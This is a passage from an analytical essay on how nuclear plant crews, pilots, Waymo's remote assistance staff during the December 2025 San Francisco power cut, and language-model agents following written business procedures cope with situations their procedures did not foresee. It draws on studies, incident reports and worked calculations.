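Civaux also shows the strengths and limits of a state-based procedure. The crew could keep the fuel cool without knowing why the pipe had cracked, which was fortunate because the first explanation was wrong. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question au Gouvernement n° 637*, the environment minister told parliament that a crack in a weld might point to poor quality control. By July, EDF had ruled out a manufacturing fault and suspected that repeated heating and cooling had cracked the metal, and that a flaw in the circuit's design had contributed. Because the fuel was safe, the crew could put off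 diagnosis for a while, but to stop the leak somebody had to find out which half of the circuit it was in.

It may help to show operators the structure of the whole procedure as well as the current step. The French researchers found that this helped operators follow the logic and apply what they knew, and the institute later stressed the point when it assessed the control room of the EPR, the next French reactor design. Researchers at Halden studied a similar tool, which displayed a procedure's purpose, and also studied the effect of adding an experienced technical specialist to the crew. Fernandes and colleagues report that 67 percent of the crews' departures from the current step had good consequences. This is close to the roughly 60 percent that Massaiu counted, so the figure alone is not evidence that the tool or the specialist improved the crews' judgement.

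Putting a procedure on screen does not automatically make it easier to use. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* reports a study in which 46 people responded to alarms in three tasks of increasing difficulty, half with paper instructions and half with digital ones. Those using paper understood the situation slightly better. The study tested only one digital design, so it provides little evidence about a system like the N4's, which checks operators' answers against the state of the plant.

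### Displays that show how the plant works

Most control rooms use mimic displays, which are diagrams of the pipes, pumps and valves with a reading beside each. The operator has to work out what the readings mean together. Ecological displays, which Vicente and Rasmussen proposed, also show the physical relationships, such as whether the amounts of water and heat entering a part of the plant match the amounts leaving it.

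The advantage for unforeseen events comes from the physics. For any tank,

rate of change of mass = inflow − outflow

Suppose meters show 100 kilograms of water a second entering a tank and 98 leaving it. The mass in the tank should be rising by 2 kilograms a second. If it is falling by 3, then 5 kilograms a second are unaccounted for. A display that shows the mass balance makes this discrepancy visible even if nobody anticipated the leak causing it. A mimic display gives the operator the same three readings, but the operator has to think of comparing them. The balance doesn't show where the water is going, and a faulty flowmeter would look much the same as a leak.

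Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays at Halden on a simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. They recruited six licensed crews from the plant that the simulator copied. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the researchers had built the displays only for the turbine side, so the results concern six turbine operators.

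The operators used three types of display. The traditional type copied the plant's old wall panels onto screens, the advanced type added small trend graphs and some graphics chosen by process experts, and the third type was ecological. Each crew had about seven hours of training and then worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures could resolve the faults in only three of them. Each scenario ran for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, when the operator could detect the trouble early, and then for about half an hour while the crew dealt with it.

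An expert observer gave points for actions on a list that specialists had drawn up beforehand. The researchers then adjusted the scores for how hard the operators had found each period, so that they could compare the displays apart from differences in workload. The pattern was as follows:

| | Before the first alarm | After the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedures could resolve the fault** | Little difference between displays | Little difference between displays |
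| **Procedures could not resolve the fault** | Operators did clearly better with ecological displays | Little difference between displays |

The effect of the display depended significantly on both the type of scenario and the phase (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02), and this interaction accounted for 12 percent of the variance in the scores. Averaged over all conditions, the type of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41).

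The result in the bottom-right cell of the table falls short of what the theory predicts. The researchers had expected ecological displays to help most with problem-solving, and a fault that no procedure covers requires the hardest kind. They suggest that the displays help in the early stages of problem-solving, when an operator notices and defines a problem. This makes sense, since a mass balance can reveal a leak without showing which valve to close. The alarms, which were the same in all three conditions, may also have removed most of the displays' advantage once they sounded.

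The result is fragile because there were only six crews. Each crew met each combination of display and scenario type once, so the ecological display's advantage is based on six short periods of monitoring, one per operator. One operator performing unusually well or badly could shift it noticeably. The analysis also tested seven effects. If none were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5 percent level would be 30 percent (1 − 0.95⁷). The researchers had predicted an advantage in scenarios without procedures, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they had not predicted that it would disappear after the first alarm.

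Another possible weakness of the scores is that the observer watched the crews in real time and presumably knew which displays they were using. Lau and colleagues cite earlier work in which different observers gave similar scores with this method, but such agreement does not rule out a shared preference for the new displays. But the operators had years of experience with the plant's own displays and only hours of practice with the ecological ones, which should have worked against the new design.

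The experiment is a good reason to try ecological displays with many more crews. It supports the claim that the displays help people notice an unforeseen event, but not that they help people fix one. Noticing early can still help a great deal in a plant where faults develop slowly. The crew at Roth's first plant that missed an alarm took 40 minutes to get back to it.

### Training for surprise

How operators respond after noticing something strange depends largely on their training. Operators traditionally practise a set response to each accident on a list. To prepare them for an accident that is not on the list, instructors have to teach something more general.

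In 1982, crews at the Bugey training centre in France took part in a study of simulated accidents such as large pipe breaks. According to IRSN, they had most trouble in the recovery phase, when they had to pursue several conflicting goals at once. The crews that managed best could anticipate how the physical processes would develop. The others kept taking more readings and making more checks, which interrupted their work and left them with a fragmented picture of the plant. This agrees with the later Halden finding that bad decisions came from gaps in engineering knowledge, although neither study tested whether teaching the physics would have helped.

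Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994), in *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, tried to determine what such teaching should contain. They focused on severe accidents, in which the core overheats beyond anything in the design basis, the instruments may be unreliable and the written guidance is looser. They divided the operator's task into monitoring, interpreting the plant's state, working out the implications, planning, acting and using feedback. They then wrote 12 accident scenarios to find out where decisions would be hard, and reviewed 19 training techniques.

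They concluded that good training starts from a model of how a skilled person does the task, and has trainees judge their own or others' performance against it. Trainees should learn by actively doing the task, with enough support that they can eventually handle all of it, and with help managing the mental load. For example, an instructor might freeze a simulated leak and ask the crew to predict the pressure in ten minutes, then run the simulator and have them explain any difference. They analysed what to teach and how, but did not measure whether crews trained this way did better in a real or simulated accident.

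In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and two colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three events that they had to practise regularly: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the events came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same events came unexpectedly. They had learned what to do, but apparently as part of a routine in which they always knew what was coming. An airline that tested them only in that routine would not have found the problem.

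In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested whether varied, unpredictable practice helps pilots handle surprises. Twenty pilots practised handling faults in a simulated aircraft that most of them did not know well. Ten practised in a predictable way, while the other ten met the same faults in varied and unpredictable circumstances. The second group took longer to identify the faults during practice, but they understood the situation better and flew better in a later surprise scenario, where all the pilots had to apply what they had learned to a new problem. The two groups did about equally well in control tests that did not require this.

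These results are encouraging because the second group gained from variety alone, without practising any more kinds of fault. However, a training department that judged the courses by how quickly pilots identified faults during practice would have chosen the wrong one, because the better method looked worse at that stage. The experiment had ten pilots in each group and tested them soon after the practice, so it cannot show how large the benefit would be for an experienced crew months later. Another limitation is that pilots could solve the surprise with the skills from the course.

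Training of this kind can prepare crews only for types of failure that the trainers know about. The airline that employed the crew of Flight 1549 had always simulated engine failures at 25,000 feet, and varying the height would probably have been useful preparation. But practising different engine failures would not have prepared the Lion Air crew for MCAS, which nobody had told 737 MAX pilots about.

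Crews and designers can also look for gaps before a control room opens. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) describes a Norwegian method in which operators, designers and managers work through a checklist and then discuss critical scenarios, asking who would notice what and what they would do. Companies have used it for oil platforms since 1990 and recently for an autonomous ferry in Stockholm. To support this approach, the paper cites a joint forum of captains, managers and regulators, after which collisions and injuries on offshore supply ships fell markedly. The fall may also have had other causes, and collisions are a familiar danger rather than an unforeseen one. Discussion can draw out knowledge that experienced people have never written down, but it can't cover situations that none of the participants imagine.

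### Automatic shutdown

An automatic shutdown system avoids much of this difficulty because it has a single response. It compares a few readings with fixed limits and stops the plant if the readings cross those limits, whatever the cause. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical publisher, describes a nuclear plant's shutdown system as a second line of defence that acts when the ordinary controls and alarms have failed to bring the plant back to normal.

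Designers have to worry about a system that fails to act in an emergency and about one that acts without need. A common solution is to use three sensors and stop the plant when any two of them agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that each sensor has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year. A plant with one sensor would then have a 1 percent chance of a needless shutdown. With three sensors, the chance that at least two give a false alarm in the same year is about

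3 × 0.01² = 0.0003

or 0.03 percent, and lower still if the alarms also have to coincide. The same sum gives the chance of missing a real emergency if each sensor has a 1 percent chance of failing to respond. Both figures are too optimistic if a common cause, such as ice, can affect all three sensors at once.

Software makes such systems more flexible but harder to check. In the computer issue of the regulator's magazine, an expert from the safety institute wrote that testing every possible value of every input would take decades even on a fast computer. The expert added that reliable software is safe only if its outputs go to a known state after any event outside the specification, such as a breakdown or an unforeseen input. Engineers can therefore protect against some inputs they have not imagined, if the system has a state that is safe in every case.

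A shutdown can be a sound response to a fault that the protection system itself caused. On 11 June 1998, during a routine test at the Belleville 2 reactor in France, the system that sprays water into the containment after an accident started by mistake. According to ASN, the French nuclear regulator, this led to an order that cut off cooling to the reactor's main pumps. The pumps stopped and the reactor shut down automatically. One of its 65 groups of control rods stuck in the raised position, but the other 64 went in, and the crew used its incident procedures to bring the plant to a safe state. The crew did not need to know why the spray had started, which the operator still could not explain when ASN reported the event.

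But stopping the chain reaction does not stop the heat. The fuel goes on producing some as its radioactive contents decay, by a common approximation

P ÷ P₀ = 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

where P₀ is the reactor's full power, T is how long it ran at that power and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. After a year at full power, the heat is about 1 percent of P₀ an hour after shutdown and 0.3 percent after five days. In a reactor as large as an N4, which produces about 4,270 megawatts of heat at full power, 0.3 percent is roughly 12 megawatts, enough to boil away some 19 tonnes of water an hour. Civaux 1 was new and had run much less than that, so it would have produced less heat when its pipe cracked. It still needed its cooling circuit five days after shutdown.

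Whether a system can be stopped safely depends on what it still needs afterward and whether people can supply it in time. A conveyor belt needs nothing, but a nuclear reactor still needs cooling, although its heat falls off and the crew usually has some time to restore cooling if it is lost. A chemical reactor may be more dangerous stopped than running if the stirrer stops while the contents are still reacting and heating up. Engineers can settle many of these cases in advance because it is easier to list what a stopped plant needs than all the reasons for stopping it.

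Automating the management of a fault is much harder than automating the shutdown of the plant. Between 1996 and 1998, the French institute had six crews at Halden work through six scenarios of about an hour, with either limited or extensive automation. When the task was a known sequence of operations, extensive automation improved results and reduced the operators' workload. When the task was to diagnose a complex and worsening fault, people and extensive automation did not perform well together, and the institute concluded that human intervention remained desirable. Six crews are too few for a firm conclusion, and automation has improved greatly since then, but the results fit the distinction between work that engineers can specify and work that they cannot.

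Unlike a driverless car, an aircraft in flight cannot stop when it is unable to continue. The nearest equivalent is landing, which requires time, a runway and an aircraft that can still fly. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, can choose an airport and land a small aircraft by itself if the pilot is incapacitated. It can bring the aircraft to safety without a pilot's help, much as a shutdown system can make a plant safe without a diagnosis of the fault. But it could not have helped Flight 1549, which had no thrust and no runway within easy reach.

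Designers can make individual functions of an aircraft stop safely. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors and stay off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. Staying off is safe because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS, so the system does not have to identify the faulty sensor. An autopilot that disconnects when its speed readings disagree, as on Air France 447, follows the same principle, but the pilots must immediately fly by hand with the same unreliable readings.

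## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

A car can stop almost anywhere, so the designers of driverless taxis use stopping as a fallback for situations they did not foresee. Before using this fallback, the car usually sends a question to a person in a distant office. This works well when a few cars need help, but on 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and a great many cars needed help on the same afternoon.

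Engineers build a driverless taxi for a defined set of conditions, called its "operational design domain", which may limit it to certain districts, roads, speeds or weather. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading American service and classes its cars as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 car does all the driving within its operational design domain, with nobody ready to take over, and should manage failures and stop safely by itself.

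Software can easily check whether a car is inside its district, but much less easily whether a street there still resembles any conditions the designers anticipated. Boy's "validity space" also left this problem open. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, note that a system may have difficulty detecting the edge of its range, and that validating such ranges is an open research problem.

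Even within the range, the software may meet something it cannot settle, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern. Engineers call passing such a case to a person escalation. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how it works:

1. The car sends a question to a remote worker, for example which lane the cones close.
2. The software keeps processing sensor data, and usually settles the matter before anyone replies.
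3. Otherwise, the worker looks at live camera views and a 3D model of the scene, and sends an answer or suggests a path.
4. The software checks the suggestion against current conditions, and follows or rejects it.
5. If it finds no safe way to proceed, the car stops. It may drive on later, or a roadside crew may have to fetch it.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

In February 2026, Waymo described its remote staff in a letter to a US senator, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published. The staff cannot steer or brake the cars, and they do not monitor particular ones. Each worker waits in a general pool, answers one question, typically within seconds, and returns to the pool. If a car loses its connection to the staff, it should find a place to pull over.

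The letter mentions one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained worker can move it onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. Waymo had never used the tool outside training. As a last resort, Tesla lets its staff take control of a car that has stopped or nearly stopped and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in the Philippines. A senior team in the United States dealt with collisions and the police.

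This arrangement avoids the long, uneventful watches that worried Bainbridge, but it leaves remote workers even less prepared, because they first see the street when the question arrives. They can rewind the video, but they have good reason to answer quickly.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, and the car drove past it. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no collision. A month earlier, Waymo had announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles to correct their software after similar incidents. The NTSB has not yet established why the worker gave the wrong answer.

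Companies assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on their replies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The assurance is more plausible when a worker suggests a path, because the sensors can detect, for example, a cyclist who rides into it. But when the software requests help identifying an object, its own evidence is often inconclusive, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer.

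### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of 20 December began with a substation fire and affected 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Under Waymo's rule for dark traffic lights, its cars treat them as four-way stops, where every driver stops and takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

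Sometimes, however, the software requested confirmation from a remote worker before crossing a junction. With so many traffic lights out, requests backed up and cars waited in the street for an answer. Confirmation was a reasonable requirement at a single junction, but apparently nobody had planned for thousands losing their lights at once. Waymo had introduced the step as a precaution in its early deployment and had not yet adapted it to the size of its fleet.

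SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator on behalf of the city's emergency services, records some of the effects:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **2:20 p.m.** | The first fire crew reached the substation, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to spend time moving it |
| **5:14 p.m.** | The city sent out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car then delayed by 40 minutes |
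| **5:43 p.m.** | A dispatcher phoned Waymo about a car that was blocking a fire engine's route to a burning building, and was still on hold ten minutes later |
| **5:55 p.m.** | Waymo suspended its service |
| **6:00 to 8:00 p.m.** | The city received more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

Firefighters who find a driverless car in their way first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker. If remote staff cannot move the car, the company may release it for a firefighter to drive. Each step takes someone away from the emergency.

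Dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo's staff. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the emergency number was receiving about 40 percent more calls than on an average day, though few of the extra calls were about driverless cars.

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. In 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) incorrectly describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo said that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two. The city counted at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved cars, and thought the true number was higher because its staff had more urgent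 work than filling in reports.

### How a small queue becomes a large one

A company can seem to have plenty of remote staff until many cars need help at once. The number of people that requests keep busy is

cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per answer ÷ 3,600

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends its remote staff one request every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. The fleet's 500 requests an hour would keep about four people busy (1,000 × 0.5 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 4.2). A company with ten people on duty would have more than twice as many as it needs.

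Then the lights go out, and each car starts sending six requests an hour. The fleet now sends 6,000 an hour, which is work for 50 people. Ten people can answer 1,200, so the backlog grows by 4,800 requests an hour.

A real queue would soon stop growing, because a car waiting at one junction cannot reach the next and send another request. If each car has only one request open at a time, the ten staff can answer each of the 1,000 cars about once every 50 minutes. Each car drives for ten of those minutes and waits for the other 40, so about 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

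San Francisco's average was much lower than in this example, at about two long stops per car over the whole period. But the requests came in a spike, so the average doesn't show how bad the worst hour was. The example also leaves out the requests that the software settles by itself. If it settled four in five, only 1,200 an hour would need an answer, and the ten staff could just keep up. The software may settle a smaller share than usual at a dark junction, since the light stays dark however long the car waits.

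In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor handling of the queue of requests could have lengthened the delays beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He presented this as speculation based on problems he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, and if staff answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to go while the one in front of it is still waiting. Amazon's lease manager had a similar problem with expired requests.

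Keeping 50 people on duty for a rare event would be expensive. Changing the rule would cost much less. If the hypothetical fleet requested help at only one dark junction in ten, five people could handle all the requests. Waymo has mainly taken this approach, with an update that gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

The drawback is that remote staff check the car's judgment at fewer junctions. Waymo told the city that its 7,000 crossings had passed without incident. That is encouraging, but by a standard rule of thumb it is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 incidents in 7,000 crossings, or 1 in 2,300. Remote staff also gave confirmation before some of those crossings, which makes them weaker evidence about crossings without it.

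### Technical problem or management failure

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

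Waymo's account is similar to Koopman's, though it emphasises the size of the power cut. The company acknowledged that it was still using a precaution from its early deployment, and someone has to be responsible for reviewing such rules as a fleet grows. The two accounts differ mainly on how far Waymo should have foreseen the problem. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said "This is not an edge case" and added that California loses power all the time.

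Any success Waymo's rule had in smaller power cuts is weak evidence for it, because such cuts mostly test whether cars cross a dark junction correctly and hardly test how many requests the staff can answer. There had also been problems with the hotline during an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, when the city's dispatchers called it five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. The problem was solved only after the mayor sent Waymo a text message. Koopman's view is therefore more convincing, at least about the company's readiness to deal with the city.

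His remedy would probably have helped but not been enough by itself. Waymo suspended rides more than three and a half hours after the first fire crew was blocked, so it had time to act sooner. But the city received most of its reports after the suspension, probably because ending rides does not clear the cars from the street. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

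Other causes may have contributed. Some experts at first suspected that the power cut had disrupted mobile networks and disconnected the cars from remote staff. Smith suggested that staff may have sent advice that the software rejected. Waymo mentions neither possibility in its explanation, which outsiders cannot test without data on individual stops.

### When the fallback is the hazard

When a car cannot continue, it should reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

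Leaving the lane can be the wrong response, even though a standard requiring it would have suited San Francisco during the power cut. In the same city on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, its software's usual response to a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* notes that regulators revoked Cruise's permit and the company eventually ceased operations.

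Pulling over makes sense after most collisions, because a car stopped in traffic can cause a second collision. In this case, pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car, and the software did not detect that somebody was. The pressuriser rule at Three Mile Island also depended on an unstated condition.

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars, too, should pull over after a collision, whether or not a remote worker has confirmed it. In Santa Monica, California, however, a Waymo car hit a student and stopped in its lane. The student, who had minor injuries, walked to the kerb. According to the NTSB, a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Keeping the car in its lane until a remote worker directs it lets a person look before it moves again, but somebody must be free to answer, which was the difficulty in the power cut.

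### What Waymo and the regulators have done since

Waymo at first claimed that its data on stopped cars was confidential, then published the three totals for the affected area. In the same proceeding, Waymo (2026) cited an earlier comment that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether remote help had been necessary. Some cars may therefore have waited for remote help unnecessarily.

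Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) made the company's staffing figures public in February. Waymo did not disclose how often its cars request help, and it withheld its standard operating procedures for remote staff as trade secrets. None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would give a rate of requests. Anyone repeating the queue calculation with real figures therefore has the number of cars and staff, but not the requests per car or the time per answer, which determine whether the staff can cope.

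At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and described what it had changed. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, besides the software update it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, or how many extra staff it had hired for surges. The city's emergency department and fire department wanted their "avoid the area" alerts to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing.

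The city has asked state regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, and to test those plans with local agencies. Koopman and Cummings also want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. Tying requirements to fleet size is sensible, because the request rule that failed in December had worked when the fleet was smaller.

A 2024 California law requires companies to let emergency workers reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds, starting no later than 1 July 2026. Regulators can measure that easily, and it would rule out another 53-minute call. But a company could meet the limit and still have too few people to move the car and clear the street, which is what the ambulance needed.

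Remote assistance still has no federal standards. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey asked the national road safety regulator to investigate the industry's practices and was working on legislation.

### Cars that kept going

Waymo's later troubles have mostly been different. In August 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported that as the company expanded to 15 American cities, its cars kept meeting situations "that they have no script to handle". A log of events in San Francisco is a poor guide to what a car will meet in a new city, for the same reason that the Good-Turing estimate fails when a system changes.

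In May 2026, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were driving into flooded streets. It also stopped carrying passengers on freeways after cars drove into construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

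Despite the changes, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, but there were workers and equipment in the zones that Waymo's cars had entered, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles judged the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

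During the power cut, the software recognized that it needed help, but the staff could not provide it fast enough. In the construction zones, the cars kept driving. Published accounts do not mention whether they requested help, but an escalation procedure does not help if the software does not recognize that a situation is unusual. More remote staff would not have solved that problem, because they respond only to requests and do not watch the cars.

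The department banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. The company then suspended freeway rides in its other cities too, but continued testing with a person behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban is a crude way to narrow the conditions in which the cars may drive, but it does not require anyone to list the situations that the software might miss on a freeway.

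Some of the same situations arise on city streets. Waymo recalled its taxis again on 20 November. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the fault concerned closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Police had taken over junctions in San Francisco during the power cut.

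## Language-model agents that follow written procedures

Companies have begun giving their office procedures to software agents. An agent of this kind is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, with access to tools for looking up a record, sending an email or entering a payment. Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026), in *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, describe one common arrangement, in which a developer turns the procedure into a "skill", a bundle of instructions, scripts and other files. An agent that handles expense claims would use it roughly as follows:

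1. At the start, the model has only a short description of each skill.
2. When a request matches a description, the model loads the full instructions. The description works as an entry condition.
3. The model reads the request, decides which step comes next and calls the tool for it.
4. It reads the result and goes on to the next step, until it finishes or passes the case to a person.

A language model doesn't fit neatly into Boy's division between the automation of machines and the automation of people, because it is software that takes instructions in ordinary English. If a sentence is vague, the model can choose an interpretation and continue. Its training text probably included many expense policies, so it will often choose the usual interpretation, much as Klein's fire commanders acted on what was typical. This helps less when a company's custom is unusual and unwritten.

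### The $250 rule

Nakayama and colleagues at IBM Japan illustrate the problem with a rule that expenses above $250 need a manager's approval. Strictly, a claim for exactly $250 is exempt, but people often use words like "above" loosely, and $250 is a likely price. A clerk who has worked in the office for a year knows how colleagues treat such claims, or asks one of them. The rule also leaves out how to find the manager's contact details and which computer system should receive the request.

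Their sample procedure has a slightly different rule. The employee first confirms that the expense is under $250. If it is over, the procedure does not apply. The employee then asks the manager of the purchasing department for approval. The rule leaves unclear whether the procedure applies to an expense of exactly $250.

The skill that a model generated from this text has the same gap: its title limits it to expenses under $250 and its constraints forbid approving anything over $250, so neither covers an expense of exactly $250. It also has the agent ask who the employee's "direct approver" is, although that person may not be the manager of the purchasing department. A developer's corrected version has the agent search the personnel records for the manager's email address, but keeps the question about the direct approver. The second error is arguably worse because the model misread a part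 of the original text that was clear.

If the company then raises the limit to $300, someone has to regenerate the skill. Any earlier corrections the developer made only in the old skill are lost, and the developer has to settle the same questions again. Nakayama and colleagues call this "SOP-skill drift" (SOP is short for standard operating procedure).

### Writing down what the procedure left out

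Their remedy is to keep the missing details in a document of their own, which they call contextual knowledge. They tested it in these steps:

1. A model writes a skill from the procedure.
2. The system looks for gaps under five headings: when to start, what information the agent needs, whether the steps are unambiguous, what the result should look like, and what to do about errors and exceptions.
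3. A developer corrects the skill, using the list of gaps.
4. The system compares the two versions to extract what the developer added. Clarifications and exceptions go into the procedure, and technical details go into the separate document.
5. The system writes a new skill from those two documents without further human help, and the researchers compare it with the developer's version.

They first tried this on three workflows, three times each. The new skill did the same job as the developer's in eight of the nine trials and partly matched it in the other. The length of the documents, in lines, may be more informative:

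| Workflow | Original procedure | Revised procedure | Revised procedure plus contextual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expense approval** | 21 | 72 | about 446 |
| **Hiring** | 32 | 110 | about 498 |
| **Copy editing** | 44 | about 95 | about 380 |

Nakayama and colleagues emphasise that the revised procedures are 75 to 84 percent shorter than the combined documents. But the revised procedures are two to three and a half times as long as the originals, and the full set of instructions is about 9 to 21 times as long as the originals. Some of the added length is probably padding, since language models tend to be wordy. Even so, the text a person can work from seems to be a small part of what the automation needed.

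A language model wrote the original expense procedure, and the other two came from examples on Indeed, a job-search website. The study involved no clerks or recruiters, so not all the added lines should be treated as the knowledge of experienced staff. The final expense workflow included escalation deadlines on days 3, 5, 7, 10 and 15, four levels of backup approver, and a rule that treats claims as possible duplicates if their wording is 80 percent similar and their amounts are within 5 percent. A person or a model invented these details. In a real finance department they would be policy decisions, and a developer trying to get a skill to run may not be the right person to make them.

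A larger test covered eight workflows, again with three trials each. This time a language model judged whether the skills were equivalent. Its verdicts depended heavily on what information it had:

| What the judge had besides the skills | Trials judged equivalent |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 12 percent (3 of 24) |
| **The contextual knowledge** | 29 percent (7 of 24) |
| **The contextual knowledge, and a report on which details recurred across runs** | 58 percent (14 of 24) |

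The paper's main result is the rise from 12 to 58 percent, but 29 of those 46 percentage points came from giving the judge the report, which did not improve the skills, as Nakayama and colleagues acknowledge. Even with the most favourable judging, 10 of the 24 new skills did not match the developer's.

Their result on revised procedures is more directly relevant to the $300 problem. When they changed the procedures in three ways, the knowledge they had saved covered 79.5 percent of the new gaps. If that figure held elsewhere, a developer would have to handle about one gap in five after a change instead of all of them. But the eight workflows came from one website and were fairly simple, and the researchers did not study how to detect outdated knowledge.

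The gap check in step 2 is useful because it raises questions before the agent handles any real claims. A missing definition of "manager" is visible from the text, but it is easier to miss a problem that depends on circumstances, such as a manager who is also the person claiming the expense.

### How well agents follow procedures

Most tests of agents before 2025 used tidy, artificial instructions and measured one ability at a time, such as planning or using tools. *SOP-Bench* (2025), by Subhrangshu Nandi and colleagues, instead tests whether agents can carry out realistic business procedures. The tasks include branching rules, ambiguous wording and steps that depend on knowledge the text does not supply. One procedure, which divides the work between call-centre and clinic staff, is straightforward for people who know the job but ambiguous for an agent.

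According to Nakayama and colleagues, leading agents completed only 27 to 48 percent of the SOP-Bench tasks. This sounds worse than it may be, because an agent can get most steps right and still fail the task. If a procedure has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability s, independently of the others, its chance of finishing correctly is

sⁿ

An agent needs only about 88 to 93 percent accuracy on each step to complete 27 to 48 percent of ten-step tasks. At 99 percent accuracy, it would complete about 90 percent. Small improvements at each step can therefore greatly raise the overall success rate. Agents have become much more capable since mid-2025, so the old scores are a poor guide to current performance.

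The kinds of mistake agents make may stay the same even as their scores change. Nakayama and colleagues cite SOP-Maze, a 2026 benchmark in which agents repeatedly lost the correct route through a procedure, coped badly with the twists of real conversation, and made calculation errors when the context was complicated. *MANTRA* (2026) tests agents' compliance with rules more formally, and validates its tests with a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

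A high score on a benchmark of this kind would show that an agent can find the right branch of a procedure. It would show how the agent handles cases the procedure does not cover only if the benchmark included such cases and rules for scoring them. For instance, the test's makers could delete one rule from a working procedure and record whether the agent invented a replacement, stopped, or escalated the case. They would also have to test the agent on the complete procedure and count needless escalations, because otherwise an agent that escalated every case would get a perfect score.

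### What a narrow task leaves out

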